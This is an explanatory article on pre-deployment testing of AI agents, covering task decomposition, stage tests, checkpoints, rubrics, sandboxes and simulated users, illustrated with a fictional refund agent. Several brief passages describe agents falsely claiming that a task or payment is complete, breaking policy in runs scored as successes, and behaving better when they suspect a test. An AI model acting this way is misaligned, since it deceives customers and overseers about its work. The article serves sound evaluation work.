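# Hierarchical task decomposition and phased simulation testing of AI agents before deployment

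## What the method is and the terms it uses

Hierarchical task decomposition with phased simulation testing is a way to test an AI agent before it does real work. A tester divides the agent's task into smaller results, tests the agent on each one in a simulated environment, and then moves it towards live use in stages. The agent advances to the next stage only when it has met a written condition. Makers of spacecraft and large software systems have long worked in roughly this way. The method is harder to apply to AI agents because an agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones on the next attempt.

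### Agents and trajectories

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools. A tool is any function in other software that the system can call, such as a database search or a payment. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition of an agent. It notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stresses independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses a language model's control over how it works. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating such systems, gives a definition that is more useful for testers. It defines an agentic system as one that keeps state from one step to the next and acts on its surroundings, and says that the system's whole course of behaviour matters, including when it asks for help and when it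 stops.

The record of one such course of behaviour is a trajectory: everything the agent saw, did and received back in a single run. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agent failures, gives it the form

$$z = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $o_0$ is what the agent observes at the start, each $a_t$ is an action, and each $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. A chatbot answering one question gives the tester one output to grade. An agent that makes thirty tool calls gives thirty, and a bad fourth call can spoil the situation in which the agent makes all the later ones.

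A language model needs a harness, or scaffold, to do any of this. The harness is the surrounding software that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and stores what the model will need later. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" to mean the model and its prompting. They treat the harness separately because it so often limits how long a task the system can finish. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness together as the thing being tested. Testing both together is better before a deployment, because the customer will use both and a new harness can change the same model's results.

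### The refund agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests that arrive by chat. A customer writes that her kettle came cracked and she wants her money back. The agent can search customer records and orders, read the refund policy, make payments, write to the case log and send email. Its task has five sub-goals, a sub-goal being an intermediate result that the task needs and that a tester can state and check separately:

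1. *Identify the customer.* Match the person in the chat to one account.
2. *Find the order.* Pick out the purchase that the complaint concerns.
3. *Check the refund policy.* Decide whether the rules allow a refund, and how much. In this shop customers have 30 days from delivery, and anything above $100 goes to a member of staff.
4. *Issue the refund.* Pay the right amount to the right card, once.
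5. *Record and notify.* Log the case and tell the customer what happened.

The shop is fictional, but Anthropic uses a very similar case as a sample test. The test checks that the agent called the tools to verify identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. It also checks that the shop's records then show a processed refund and a resolved ticket.

### What one score leaves out

If the customer never gets her money, a pass-or-fail mark records the failure but not its cause, and each possible cause needs a different repair. The agent may have opened the account of another customer with the same name, picked last year's order, misread the policy, or sent the payment system an amount in the wrong format. It may also have done everything right up to the payment, skipped the payment, and told her that the money was on its way, which is why a test should check the payment records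 and not the agent's closing message.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this in computer-security tasks. The researchers built one task to measure whether a model could retain a piece of information and use it many steps later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, and it looked forgetful if judged only by the final scores. The researchers found from the trajectories that in many of the failed runs the model had never found the information, so those runs are not evidence about its memory either way. A failed run may also contain several errors, so a developer can fix a real fault and see the run fail again. *ProbeAgent* builds this possibility into its definitions.

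An agent can also pass a test despite making errors along the way. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' tool calls one at a time and checked whether each was valid at the moment the agent made it. A call was valid if the tool existed, the arguments fitted, and any record it referred to was current. On a sample of 200 multi-turn tasks, one agent built on GPT-5.4 reached the right result 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were valid from the first call to the last. In the other runs, it usually recovered from its invalid calls. How much an invalid call matters depends on what the call does. A rejected search wastes a second or two, but when an agent moves money or changes permanent records, the point at which a run first goes wrong can determine whether recovery is possible.

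Some runs pass despite serious errors. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models on retail and airline service tasks similar to the refund agent's. They found that in 27–78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes, the agent broke the proper procedure somewhere. It might, for example, act against the shop's policy or tell the customer about a policy that does not exist. GPT-5 did most of the judging and was also one of the models under test, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand and found flaws in the benchmark, including quirks of the simulated customer that let agents succeed by accident.

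A test can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

Chen and colleagues observe across the literature that a single pass-or-fail signal reveals less as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by scoring the steps. OpenAI's documentation similarly recommends that developers grade "traces", another word for trajectories, to find out why an agent succeeds or fails.

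### Three kinds of division

Someone has to decide what the steps are before they can be scored. The word "decomposition" is ambiguous here because people use it for three different activities.

An agent often divides its own task while it works. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, distinguishes agents that split the goal before they start from agents that extend or revise the plan as results come in. How finely the task should be split depends on the system that carries out the plan. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), goals that are too coarse overwhelm the part that executes them, and splits that are too fine add coordination work. The refund agent might therefore write a plan of three lines or nine, or work without one.

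That plan is a poor standard for grading the agent. It changes from run to run, and agents often depart from it, so a tester may be grading steps the agent never took. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models declare a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary step-by-step loop that left them free to depart from it. A program checked whether the declared steps occurred in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on web tasks, and it fell sharply as plans got longer. Departing from a plan is sometimes sensible, since an agent learns things as it works.

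The tester therefore divides the task separately for measurement and uses the same division for every run and every agent. For the refund agent, this division is the list of five sub-goals. Each sub-goal has a checkpoint (some papers say "milestone"), which is observable evidence in the trajectory that the agent reached the sub-goal. Shao and colleagues give credit only when this evidence appears, for instance in a service's reply, and not for an attempt. The agent does not need to know the list or follow its order. If it reads the refund policy before it looks for the kettle, both checkpoints still count. A task stage is the part of the task between one sub-goal and the next.

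The testing programme is itself divided into testing phases, which are periods with a set level of realism and a set degree of access to real systems. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes such a programme for AI that steers satellites. The controller is tested first in a simple software model and then in a detailed one. Next it runs on the actual flight processor, with a simulator supplying the rest of the satellite, and then with real sensors and actuators. It is then tested with robots or air bearings that mimic motion in space, and finally in orbit. A shop testing a refund agent might begin with made-up customers and a dummy payment system, move on to copies of last month's requests, then let the agent draft refunds for staff to approve, and finally let it pay out small sums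 alone.

Task stages and testing phases are easy to confuse because both happen in order. The period between finishing the policy check and paying the refund is a task stage. The month when staff approve every refund is a testing phase, during which the agent works through all five sub-goals many times.

The rest of the vocabulary concerns the running of tests:

| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
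|---|---|---|
| Stage test | A test of one task stage by itself | Does the agent pay correctly once the policy check is done? |
| Prepared state | A starting situation that the tester builds so that a run can begin in the middle of a task | Customer known, order found, policy checked, nothing paid yet |
| End-to-end test | A test in which the agent does the whole task from its ordinary starting point | From the customer's first message to the final email |
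| Sandbox | An isolated environment in which an agent's actions should not reach real systems | A copy of the shop's software in which payments move no money |
| Release gate | The written condition an agent must meet before it enters the next testing phase | No payment to a wrong account in an agreed number of runs |
| Decisive error | A mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success | Choosing last year's order |

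### Where the method comes from

The tester's list of sub-goals is modeled on hierarchical task analysis, a technique from human factors, the study of people at work with machines and systems. Researchers developed it in the 1960s because classical time-and-motion study was poorly suited to complex, non-repetitive work. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, recalls that the pioneers wanted a way to determine what training people needed, and did not foresee how widely the technique would spread. The analyst states the overall goal, splits it into sub-goals, and keeps splitting until single operations remain, with "plans" that specify when and in what order a person performs them. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the analyst settles the purpose of the analysis before splitting anything, which matters because the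 method sets no standard depth. Analysts go into as much detail as they need to find the source of a failure, or of a serious risk of one, and an agent's tester has much the same aim.

The agent's own plan, by contrast, comes from hierarchical task network planning, a branch of AI that goes back to 1970s programs such as NOAH. The planner replaces each compound task with simpler ones until only directly executable actions remain, and tracks which must come before which. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* finds the same structure in language-model agents that work in physical or simulated surroundings. Unlike this kind of planner, which produces a plan to carry out, a tester needs each part to leave evidence that an outsider could check.

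Stage tests and end-to-end tests come from software engineering. A unit test checks one component alone, an integration test checks several working together, and a system test checks the finished product. Engineers repeat old tests after every change to catch new faults. Mirto and colleagues consider these practices still necessary for agents but no longer sufficient, since agents behave less consistently from run to run than ordinary programs and are harder to separate into parts.

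### What the method promises, and on what assumptions

Testers want the method to show where an agent fails, help them estimate how it will do on the whole task, and keep early failures harmless.

The method assumes that a fault usually appears in the stage where it arises, which makes it easy to locate. This is often reasonable. If a stage test starts with the right customer and order already in place, little can go wrong except the agent's reading of the policy. But an agent that confuses two customers with the same name may pass through every later stage with no visible error until the wrong customer gets an email. A tester who looked only at where the error appeared would try to fix the notifications instead of the step that identifies the customer.

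The estimate for the whole task draws on an old engineering idea that a system will meet its requirements if its parts meet theirs and fit together. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea exact for controllers that learn by trial and error. In its labyrinth example, each controller crosses one room and has to get from its entry condition to its exit condition with at least a stated probability. If all of them do, the whole route has a guaranteed minimum probability of success. The guarantee requires every controller to meet its requirement from every entry condition, which is hard for a refund agent to satisfy because the agent is a single system that carries the whole conversation into each stage. A tester who prepares a state for the payment stage will tend to write a tidy history, while in the live shop the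 agent reaches that stage after its own detours, with a customer who has lost patience. Any forecast built from stage tests therefore depends on the transport assumption, which is that success rates measured from prepared states also hold, or are upper limits, for the states an agent reaches in deployment.

Letting a system fail early and harmlessly in simulation addresses what Hobbs and colleagues describe as a "trust gap". Operators do not trust a system that has had little testing, so they give it few chances to be tested further. In simulation, a controller can lose any number of satellites without harm. This approach assumes that the sandbox contains the agent and that the serious failures appear early. However, a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world will not produce the failures which that feature causes. Engineers in ground robotics can often use such an unexpected failure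 to improve the simulator, but in space it may end the mission, so the satellite programme introduces real components gradually.

Testing language models raises a particular difficulty called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its worst behaviour will first appear with real customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the range of things it can do. On that principle, an agent that can pay out at most $100 per case faces a less strict release gate than one with unrestricted use of the shop's payment system.

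## Dividing a task into sub-goals that can be tested

A tester cannot set a release gate for the refund agent until each of the five sub-goals is precisely defined. "Check the refund policy" could mean that the agent opened the policy page or that it reached the decision the policy requires, and an agent can open the page but still reach the wrong decision. Planning research offers a way to break such a task into parts, and reinforcement learning research shows what each part must specify to be testable.

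### From a compound task to single actions

Hierarchical task network planning splits a task into smaller ones until only actions, called primitive tasks, remain. Each primitive task has preconditions, meaning facts that must hold before it can run. The planner also adds ordering constraints, which usually fix the order of only some pairs of tasks.

"Issue the refund" might expand like this:

| Action | Precondition | Comes after |
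|---|---|---|
| Look up how the customer paid | The order is known | Finding the order |
| Look for an earlier refund | The order is known | Finding the order |
| Send the payment | The policy allows the amount, the card is known, and no earlier refund exists | Both look-ups and the policy check |
| Read back the payment record | A payment exists | Sending the payment |

The agent may do the two look-ups in either order, but it needs both before it pays.

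Planners distinguish a compound task, which they define only through other tasks, from a goal task, which states a condition to bring about. A compound task might be "Send the payment, then read back the record," while a goal task might be "The payment record shows one refund of $40 to the customer's card." The goal task suits testing better because a tester can check whether the condition holds, regardless of how the agent got there.

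A precondition specifies when an action may run, but a tester also needs a minimum success rate for the agent's performance of that action.

### Entry, exit, time limit and probability

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, add that figure for controllers that learn by trial and error. The 2023 paper by Neary and colleagues extends the framework to controllers that see only part of their surroundings. Both papers build a large task out of "subsystems", and describe each subsystem $c$ by four things:

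$$c = (\mathcal{I}_c, \mathcal{F}_c, T_c, \pi_c)$$

The first item, $\mathcal{I}_c$, is the set of states in which the subsystem may start, $\mathcal{F}_c$ is the set of states that count as finishing, $T_c$ is the number of steps it has, and $\pi_c$ is its policy, the learned rule that picks each action. The designer then attaches a required success probability $p_c$:

$$\Pr(\text{reach } \mathcal{F}_c \text{ within } T_c \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s) \ge p_c \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{I}_c$$

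For the payment stage of the refund agent, the entry condition might be that the customer, order and approved amount are known and the refund has not yet been paid. The exit condition is that the payment record contains exactly one correct refund. The limit might be ten tool calls. Without a limit, an agent that kept repeating the same steps would never count as having failed. The required probability of success might be 0.99.

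Stages also have to fit together. Neary and colleagues call a collection of subsystems composable if, for every pair $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathcal{F}_{c_i} \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{c_j} \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{F}_{c_i} \cap \mathcal{I}_{c_j} = \emptyset$$

In other words, subsystem $j$ must be able to start from every state in which subsystem $i$ finishes, or from none of them. Suppose the policy check can approve refunds on orders paid by card or gift voucher, but the shop built and tested the payment stage only for cards. Both stages could pass their tests, and the system would still be unable to complete a voucher refund. The shop would have to extend the payment stage to vouchers, or treat voucher orders as a separate exit with its own stage.

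### The labyrinth

Each subsystem crosses one room of the labyrinth. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach a goal in the bottom left corner with a probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the run.

The simplest version of the labyrinth has 1,600 states, covering every position and orientation. The researchers reduce it to a much smaller high-level model by merging two states if exactly the same subsystems can start from them and either both or neither are in the goal. The result is roughly a map of doorways, plus one failure state. Running subsystem $c$ leads to the next doorway with probability $p_c$ and to the failure state with probability $1 - p_c$. A "meta-policy" chooses the route by deciding which subsystem to run at each doorway.

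The main theorem is a guarantee for the whole task. If every subsystem meets its requirement from every one of its entry states, then

$$\Pr(\text{the real system completes the task}) \ge \Pr(\text{the high-level model reaches its goal})$$

The proof is by induction on the rooms along the route. Suppose the bound holds up to some doorway. The agent may arrive there in any of several states, and its chance of crossing the next room is the average of its chances from those states, weighted by how likely each state is. Each of those chances is at least $p_c$, so the average is too, whatever the weights. A tester therefore does not need to know how often the earlier stages leave the agent in each state. This argument requires the subsystem to succeed with probability at least $p_c$ from every entry state. If it were weak from a few of them, an earlier stage might leave the agent in those states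 more often than the tests did, and the bound would fail.

On a fixed route the model's success probability is the product of the $p_c$. If five stages in sequence share the burden equally, each needs

$$p \ge 0.95^{1/5} \approx 0.990$$

If five stages each met only a 0.95 probability of success, the guaranteed probability for the whole task would be about 0.77. The stages can have different requirements, but Neary and colleagues choose the requirements with the smallest possible sum, which makes them equal when there is a single route.

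In the 2023 experiment, one subsystem did not meet its requirement. Each action had a 10% chance of turning into a different one. The algorithm first planned the shortest route, straight down through the lava rooms, which needed four subsystems. Partway through training, it required two of them to succeed almost always and the other two to succeed with probability 0.97. One of the latter two, which had to cross the upper lava room, reached a success probability of only 0.88 after its full budget of 500,000 training steps.

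The algorithm then recalculated the requirements, using 0.88 as the maximum for that room and the success rates already achieved elsewhere as minimums. It looked for the requirements closest to what the subsystems could already do. No route through the upper lava room could now reach 0.95, so the new plan went around the lava through five rooms, each with a requirement of 0.99, the figure calculated above. The subsystems met this requirement after further training. If no set of requirements had worked, the designer would have had to lower the overall target, allow more training or divide the task further. Similarly, if a shop's agent cannot get past 0.88 on claims for damaged goods, the shop could send those claims to staff and keep the strict requirement for the rest.

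The model's predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole system. In a harder version, where the agent saw only a camera-like view of its surroundings, the lava subsystem's success reached 0.94 and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole task. The algorithm again changed route. Another experiment rearranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths. By the fourth, the algorithm could assemble a route from subsystems it had already trained and correctly predict that the route would meet the 0.95 requirement before the system had run in that labyrinth.

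These results have two limits. First, the theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state, but the researchers estimated each rate as an average over 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states. They acknowledge that the estimates are rough, particularly in a version with continuous movement, where each subsystem has infinitely many entry states. Second, the designer supplied the entry and exit sets. For this reason, the researchers call it unfair to compare the combined system's training steps (fewer than two million) with those of a single controller for the whole labyrinth (about thirty million).

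### When the state includes a whole conversation

Much of this does not hold for an agent built on a language model. The labyrinth agent's situation is a position and an orientation, while the refund agent's situation includes its context, which is all the text the model reads before choosing its next action, including the customer's messages, search results and the agent's own earlier remarks. Two runs can both satisfy "order found, $40 approved, nothing paid" and differ by twenty pages of text, any of which might affect the model's next action.

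Nobody can list every state in such an entry set, so nobody can measure success from the worst one. Grouping states because the same stage can start from them also discards the differences that may matter most. Without a full list, nobody can check composability either, since the policy check can end in conversations that the tests of the payment stage never covered.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) responds by measuring something narrower. Its starting points for stages, which are prepared states, specify four things: the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information already revealed to it and the budget for the stage. If $S_i$ is success at stage $i$ and $I$ is this whole set of specifications, the quantity to measure is

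$$q_i = \Pr(S_i = 1 \mid S_{<i} = 1, I)$$

This is the chance of passing stage $i$ when the required earlier stages are complete and the agent starts from the specified state. The tester must run the complete system, including its prompt, tools and memory. The result covers only the entry states the tester prepared, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the whole task. Applying it to the live shop requires the transport assumption.

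Language-model agents also differ from the labyrinth controllers in how stages end. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism stops a subsystem as soon as it reaches its exit. The refund agent has no such mechanism, so it may keep acting after it completes a stage and spoil the result. However, it can notice that it has opened the wrong account and go back, whereas a labyrinth controller that misses its exit cannot recover.

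### Evidence of the result

Testers define a stage for these agents largely by its checkpoint, so the choice of evidence matters a great deal. An agent's own claim that it has finished is poor evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 command-line tasks. Whenever an agent declared that it had finished, the harness checked the work and sent the agent back if something was missing. Of these declarations, 92% came from runs that never passed. A payment request can also fail, so the refund's checkpoint should be based on the payment record.

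An agent can also lose a result it has already achieved. In the same study, which scored the work every 30 minutes, 65 runs ended noticeably below an earlier score, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can damage a good position. Most runs did not regress, but checking the exit condition again at the end takes little effort.

In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a checkpoint matters. The OS-Themis system judges recorded runs of agents operating phones, desktop computers and websites. One model picks out the steps that decide whether the run succeeded, called milestones, and writes down what each should have changed on the screen. A second model compares the screenshots before and after each milestone. A third looks for anything the first two missed, and a fourth gives the verdict. The researchers tried the system on 1,409 recorded runs (called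 "tasks" in their statistics). It picked an average of about 7 milestones per run, or 36% of all steps. The average share per run was higher, at 58%, because many runs were so short that nearly every step was a milestone.

With the full system, 92.8% of the runs judged successful had actually succeeded. Without the written description of what each step should have changed, this fell to 84.6% because the checking model became too lenient. A checkpoint that names the refund amount, the card and the number of payments gives the checking model specific details to compare, while one that only says "the refund went through" encourages the same leniency.

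One example shows how a run can pass every checkpoint and still fail. The agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note on a phone. The first set of milestones covered opening the app, opening the note, placing the cursor and typing the text, and the checking model passed all four. But the agent had typed a lowercase "w" and had not saved the file, and the third model detected both mistakes. The milestones described steps towards the result, but none required a saved file with exactly the right text.

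OS-Themis chooses its milestones after seeing the run, so it can follow an agent that takes an unusual route. But the milestones then differ from run to run. A shop that wants to measure how often its agent passes the policy check needs a fixed list instead.

### Partial credit and weighted rubrics

Checkpoints let a tester give an agent credit for the part of a task it completed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the first version of the command-line benchmark, divides each task into a few meaningful subtasks, checks each one separately and scores an agent by the share it completes. The rubric is a more elaborate form, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of sub-criteria that a judge scores independently.

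A weighted rubric tree arranges the criteria in levels. The whole task is at the top, the sub-goals are below it, and at the bottom are yes-or-no checks worth 1 or 0. The score of any higher item $v$ is the weighted average of the items directly under it:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\sum_u w_u \, \text{score}(u)}{\sum_u w_u}$$

Suppose the shop gives the five sub-goals weights of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 2, with the 4 for the refund. The refund has three checks: right amount (weight 1), right card (1) and paid exactly once (2). An agent that pays the customer twice but does everything else correctly scores 0.5 on the refund and 0.8 on the whole task, a high score for an agent that loses the shop money. The tester can prevent this by marking "paid exactly once" as critical, so that failing it reduces the total to zero.

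Partial scores on benchmarks can be far higher than completion rates. In thirty of the tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an agent must work out from examples how a scientific or engineering program behaves, and then rebuild it. The average score was 0.221 when only complete success counted and 0.653 with partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports a similar gap on 108 office and professional tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent in its June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

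Partial scores are useful to developers because an agent that gets through most of a task needs different repairs from one that never starts. But they are a poor guide to whether an agent is ready for release. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). A release gate should therefore count only completed tasks and leave partial scores to the developers improving the agent.

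### How finely to divide

If the shop tests the policy check and the payment as one stage, a failure might come from a misread rule or a badly formatted amount. Smaller stages separate these causes and leave fewer steps to search when something goes wrong. But each extra stage needs its own prepared states, and the success probability required of each stage rises with the number of stages. Five stages in sequence need about 0.990 each for an overall success probability of 0.95, but twenty need about 0.997, which takes many more runs to establish.

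Extra checks can make a judgement worse. When Li, Wu and colleagues had OS-Themis check every step instead of only the milestones, the share of its "successful" verdicts that were right dropped from 92.8% to 79.7%. They think a long list of trivial successes hid the few failures that mattered. This is more of a problem for a language model that has to weigh all the evidence at the end than for a program that looks up a payment record.

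Much of the conflict goes away if each stage can contain several checks. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27 checks per task, but it runs each task as a whole, and a check needs no prepared state of its own. The refund agent can likewise have five stages with several checks in each. The labyrinth's subsystems meet at doorways, where few different states are possible, which suggests putting stage boundaries at similar points. After the policy check, the payment stage mainly needs the account, the order and the approved amount, so a tester can describe its starting state fairly well. The state in the middle of an argument with the customer would be much harder to reproduce.

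### Other valid routes

The main weakness of a fixed list is that an agent can lose marks for solving the task in a way the tester did not expect. Models normally differ in how they approach a task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, two models attempting the same task shared on average only 3% of their exact commands, and only 18% when counting just the program and the script or subcommand it ran.

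Some common measures penalize an agent for taking different steps from a reference plan. Lassiter and Bent describe a plan-adherence score that compares the agent's actions with the reference plan's, position by position. If the refund agent runs one extra search and then follows a five-step reference plan exactly, every later action is one position late and the agent can score zero. Lassiter and Bent also list a granularity score, which compares the agent's number of steps with a reference number and has a proposed pass mark of 0.75. An agent that needs only four steps where the reference took eight scores 0.5 and fails.

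Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to check outcomes on complex tasks rather than enforce a rigid sequence of tools. *OSWorld 2.0* does this by scoring the final state against all its checkpoints in no fixed order. In one of its tasks, the agent can succeed either by clicking through the program's windows or by editing the underlying data directly. A checkpoint that required a click on a particular button would fail an agent that edited the data.

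Some unexpected approaches are wrong, though. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where checking only the waypoints would also accept a driving route. The paper therefore describes checking for both credit that the agent did not earn and correct work that the rubric undervalues. Two people complete each task from start to finish, and then several strong agents attempt it. The agents' runs reveal solutions that the task's author had not thought of, and the task or its scoring is revised where necessary. A shop can similarly read the runs that miss a checkpoint but end with correct records, and decide whether the agent or the checkpoint was at fault. For example, an agent that never opens the policy page has done nothing wrong if the harness already puts the refund policy in its instructions.

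Scoring only the final state ignores the order of events. An agent that pays first and confirms the customer's identity afterwards can leave the same records as one that confirms identity first. Lassiter and Bent, using a shop's returns as their example, point out that different orders also lead to different failures if something interrupts the agent halfway. If the refund agent stops after paying but before logging the case, the next agent to pick it up may pay again. From the task network's ordering constraints, the tester can enforce the few that prevent harm, such as identity before payment, and leave the agent free to do the rest in any order.

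## Simulating the environment for each sub-goal

To test whether the refund agent confirms identity before it pays, a tester needs a simulated shop where the agent's mistakes don't cost anyone money. The tester prepares a starting state, supplies tools and a customer, introduces some faults, runs the test many times and grades the results.

A recent example is Thinkingbox, a sandbox that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. Each task has five parts:

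$$x = (b_0, g, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C})$$

Here, $b_0$ is the initial state of the databases, $g$ is the customer's goal, $\mathcal{T}$ is the agent's set of tools, $\mathcal{U}$ is the rule by which a simulated customer replies, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of checks that the agent cannot see.

### Preparing the starting state

To test the payment stage, the tester creates an account, an order for a $40 kettle delivered 12 days ago, a card, and a payment record with no refund. The agent also needs the conversation up to that point, which the tester can write by hand or take from a real run saved when the policy check ended. A saved run keeps the agent's detours, but a hand-written conversation is easier to vary. Results from either may not carry over to the live shop.

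The task must be possible from the prepared state. In *BizAgentBench*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company by building one complete correct run of each task and replaying it from the start. They replayed the whole task even when they had already checked its parts, because one part can use up money or time that another needs. They also recorded runs that each broke a particular rule and confirmed that the checks rejected them. For the refund agent, the correct run would pay $40 once, and a rule-breaking run would pay it twice.

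A starting state can also be too clean. The *BizAgentBench* environment contains 789 documents, including outdated rules and rules for similar products. The correct runs read an average of 5.4 documents per task, while an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened 20.1. Thinkingbox's retail databases, by contrast, hold 86 rows in 22 tables. An agent searching for a customer is unlikely to find two with the same name unless the tester has added the second.

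Finally, every run has to start from the same state. Thinkingbox resets the databases and opens a separate set of tools for each attempt. Otherwise, the refund from the first run of the kettle test might still be in the database when the second run starts.

### Supplying the tools

The simplest substitute for a real tool is a scripted mock, a function that returns a fixed reply. A mock payment tool might answer "payment accepted" every time, which is enough to test whether the agent sent the right amount to the right card. But a scripted mock doesn't record earlier calls. If a careful agent looks up the payment record and a second mock returns an empty list, the agent has good reason to pay again. The test would then have caused the duplicate payment it was meant to detect.

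Another approach is to have a language model imitate the tools by making up a plausible reply to each call, so nobody has to build them. ToolEmu (2023) is an early example. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that ToolEmu and similar systems make large-scale tests possible with little human effort, but warns that the imitating model may invent things. For example, an imitated order search could give one delivery date for the kettle at the start of a conversation and another at the end.

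A stateful sandbox avoids such contradictions because its tools read and change an actual database. When the refund agent pays, a row appears in the payment table, and any later search finds it. However, someone has to build the sandbox, and it contains only the rules and quirks its builders knew about.

Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests in real applications instead, including Gmail. This gave them realistic behaviour but less control over the starting state. They could send new messages to the test inbox but could not change a message's date. A shop would have the same difficulty testing its 30-day limit, because the test needs an order delivered 31 days ago. In a sandbox, a tester could set that delivery date with one edit.

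| Simulator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted mock tools | Whether the agent picks the right tool and sends the right amount | What follows from a payment, since no record changes |
| Tools imitated by a language model | How the agent behaves with tools that nobody has built yet | Whether the records end up correct, since replies may conflict |
| Stateful sandbox | Wrong, missing and extra changes to the records | Problems caused by features of the real system that the builders left out |
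| Simulated customer | Whether the agent asks for what it needs | How often the agent will succeed with real customers |
| Physics simulator | Which robot controller is likely to do better | The exact success rate on a real robot |

### Supplying the customer

In most of these tests, another language model plays the customer. Thinkingbox gives it a fixed opening message and a list of facts that it may reveal when the agent asks. The customer model sees only the conversation and is instructed not to invent names, dates or numbers. In the kettle case, the opening message would mention the crack, and the customer would give her name and email address only when the agent asked for them.

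The model playing the customer does not always follow these instructions. Li, Ko and colleagues had two other language models check 19,390 of its replies for consequential claims it had no basis for, and the checkers flagged 6.3%. Two people then reviewed a sample. They agreed with all 60 "no problem" verdicts but only about half of the 60 flags, so the true rate is probably lower.

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on which model plays the customer. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, a widely used set of customer-service tests. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across the seven. On the retail tasks alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%.

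In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated customer broke its instructions. The most common breach across all runs was giving information before the agent asked for it. For example, a customer who opens with her full name and email address has already completed most of the refund agent's first sub-goal. This lowered the success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call. Those runs still counted as passes, although they tested less. The 24.4% is approximate because one language model both wrote and applied the criteria for these breaches, and one person checked only a small sample.

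Early disclosure matters more when the agent has a lot to find out. Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash everything the customer knew in the opening message, and its success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. Giving it the relevant company documents instead raised the rate only to 50.0%. Most of the difficulty lay in getting facts from the customer and keeping track of them. A talkative simulated customer makes both easier.

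In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its runs with people. It did better with most general-purpose models in the customer's role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at once, and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.

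Making the simulated customers more human is hard. Zhou and colleagues tried four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or users. The agent did worse with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the role instructions. They also rewrote one model's prompt to match what they had learned about real customers. In a small trial, some of the model's behaviors became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

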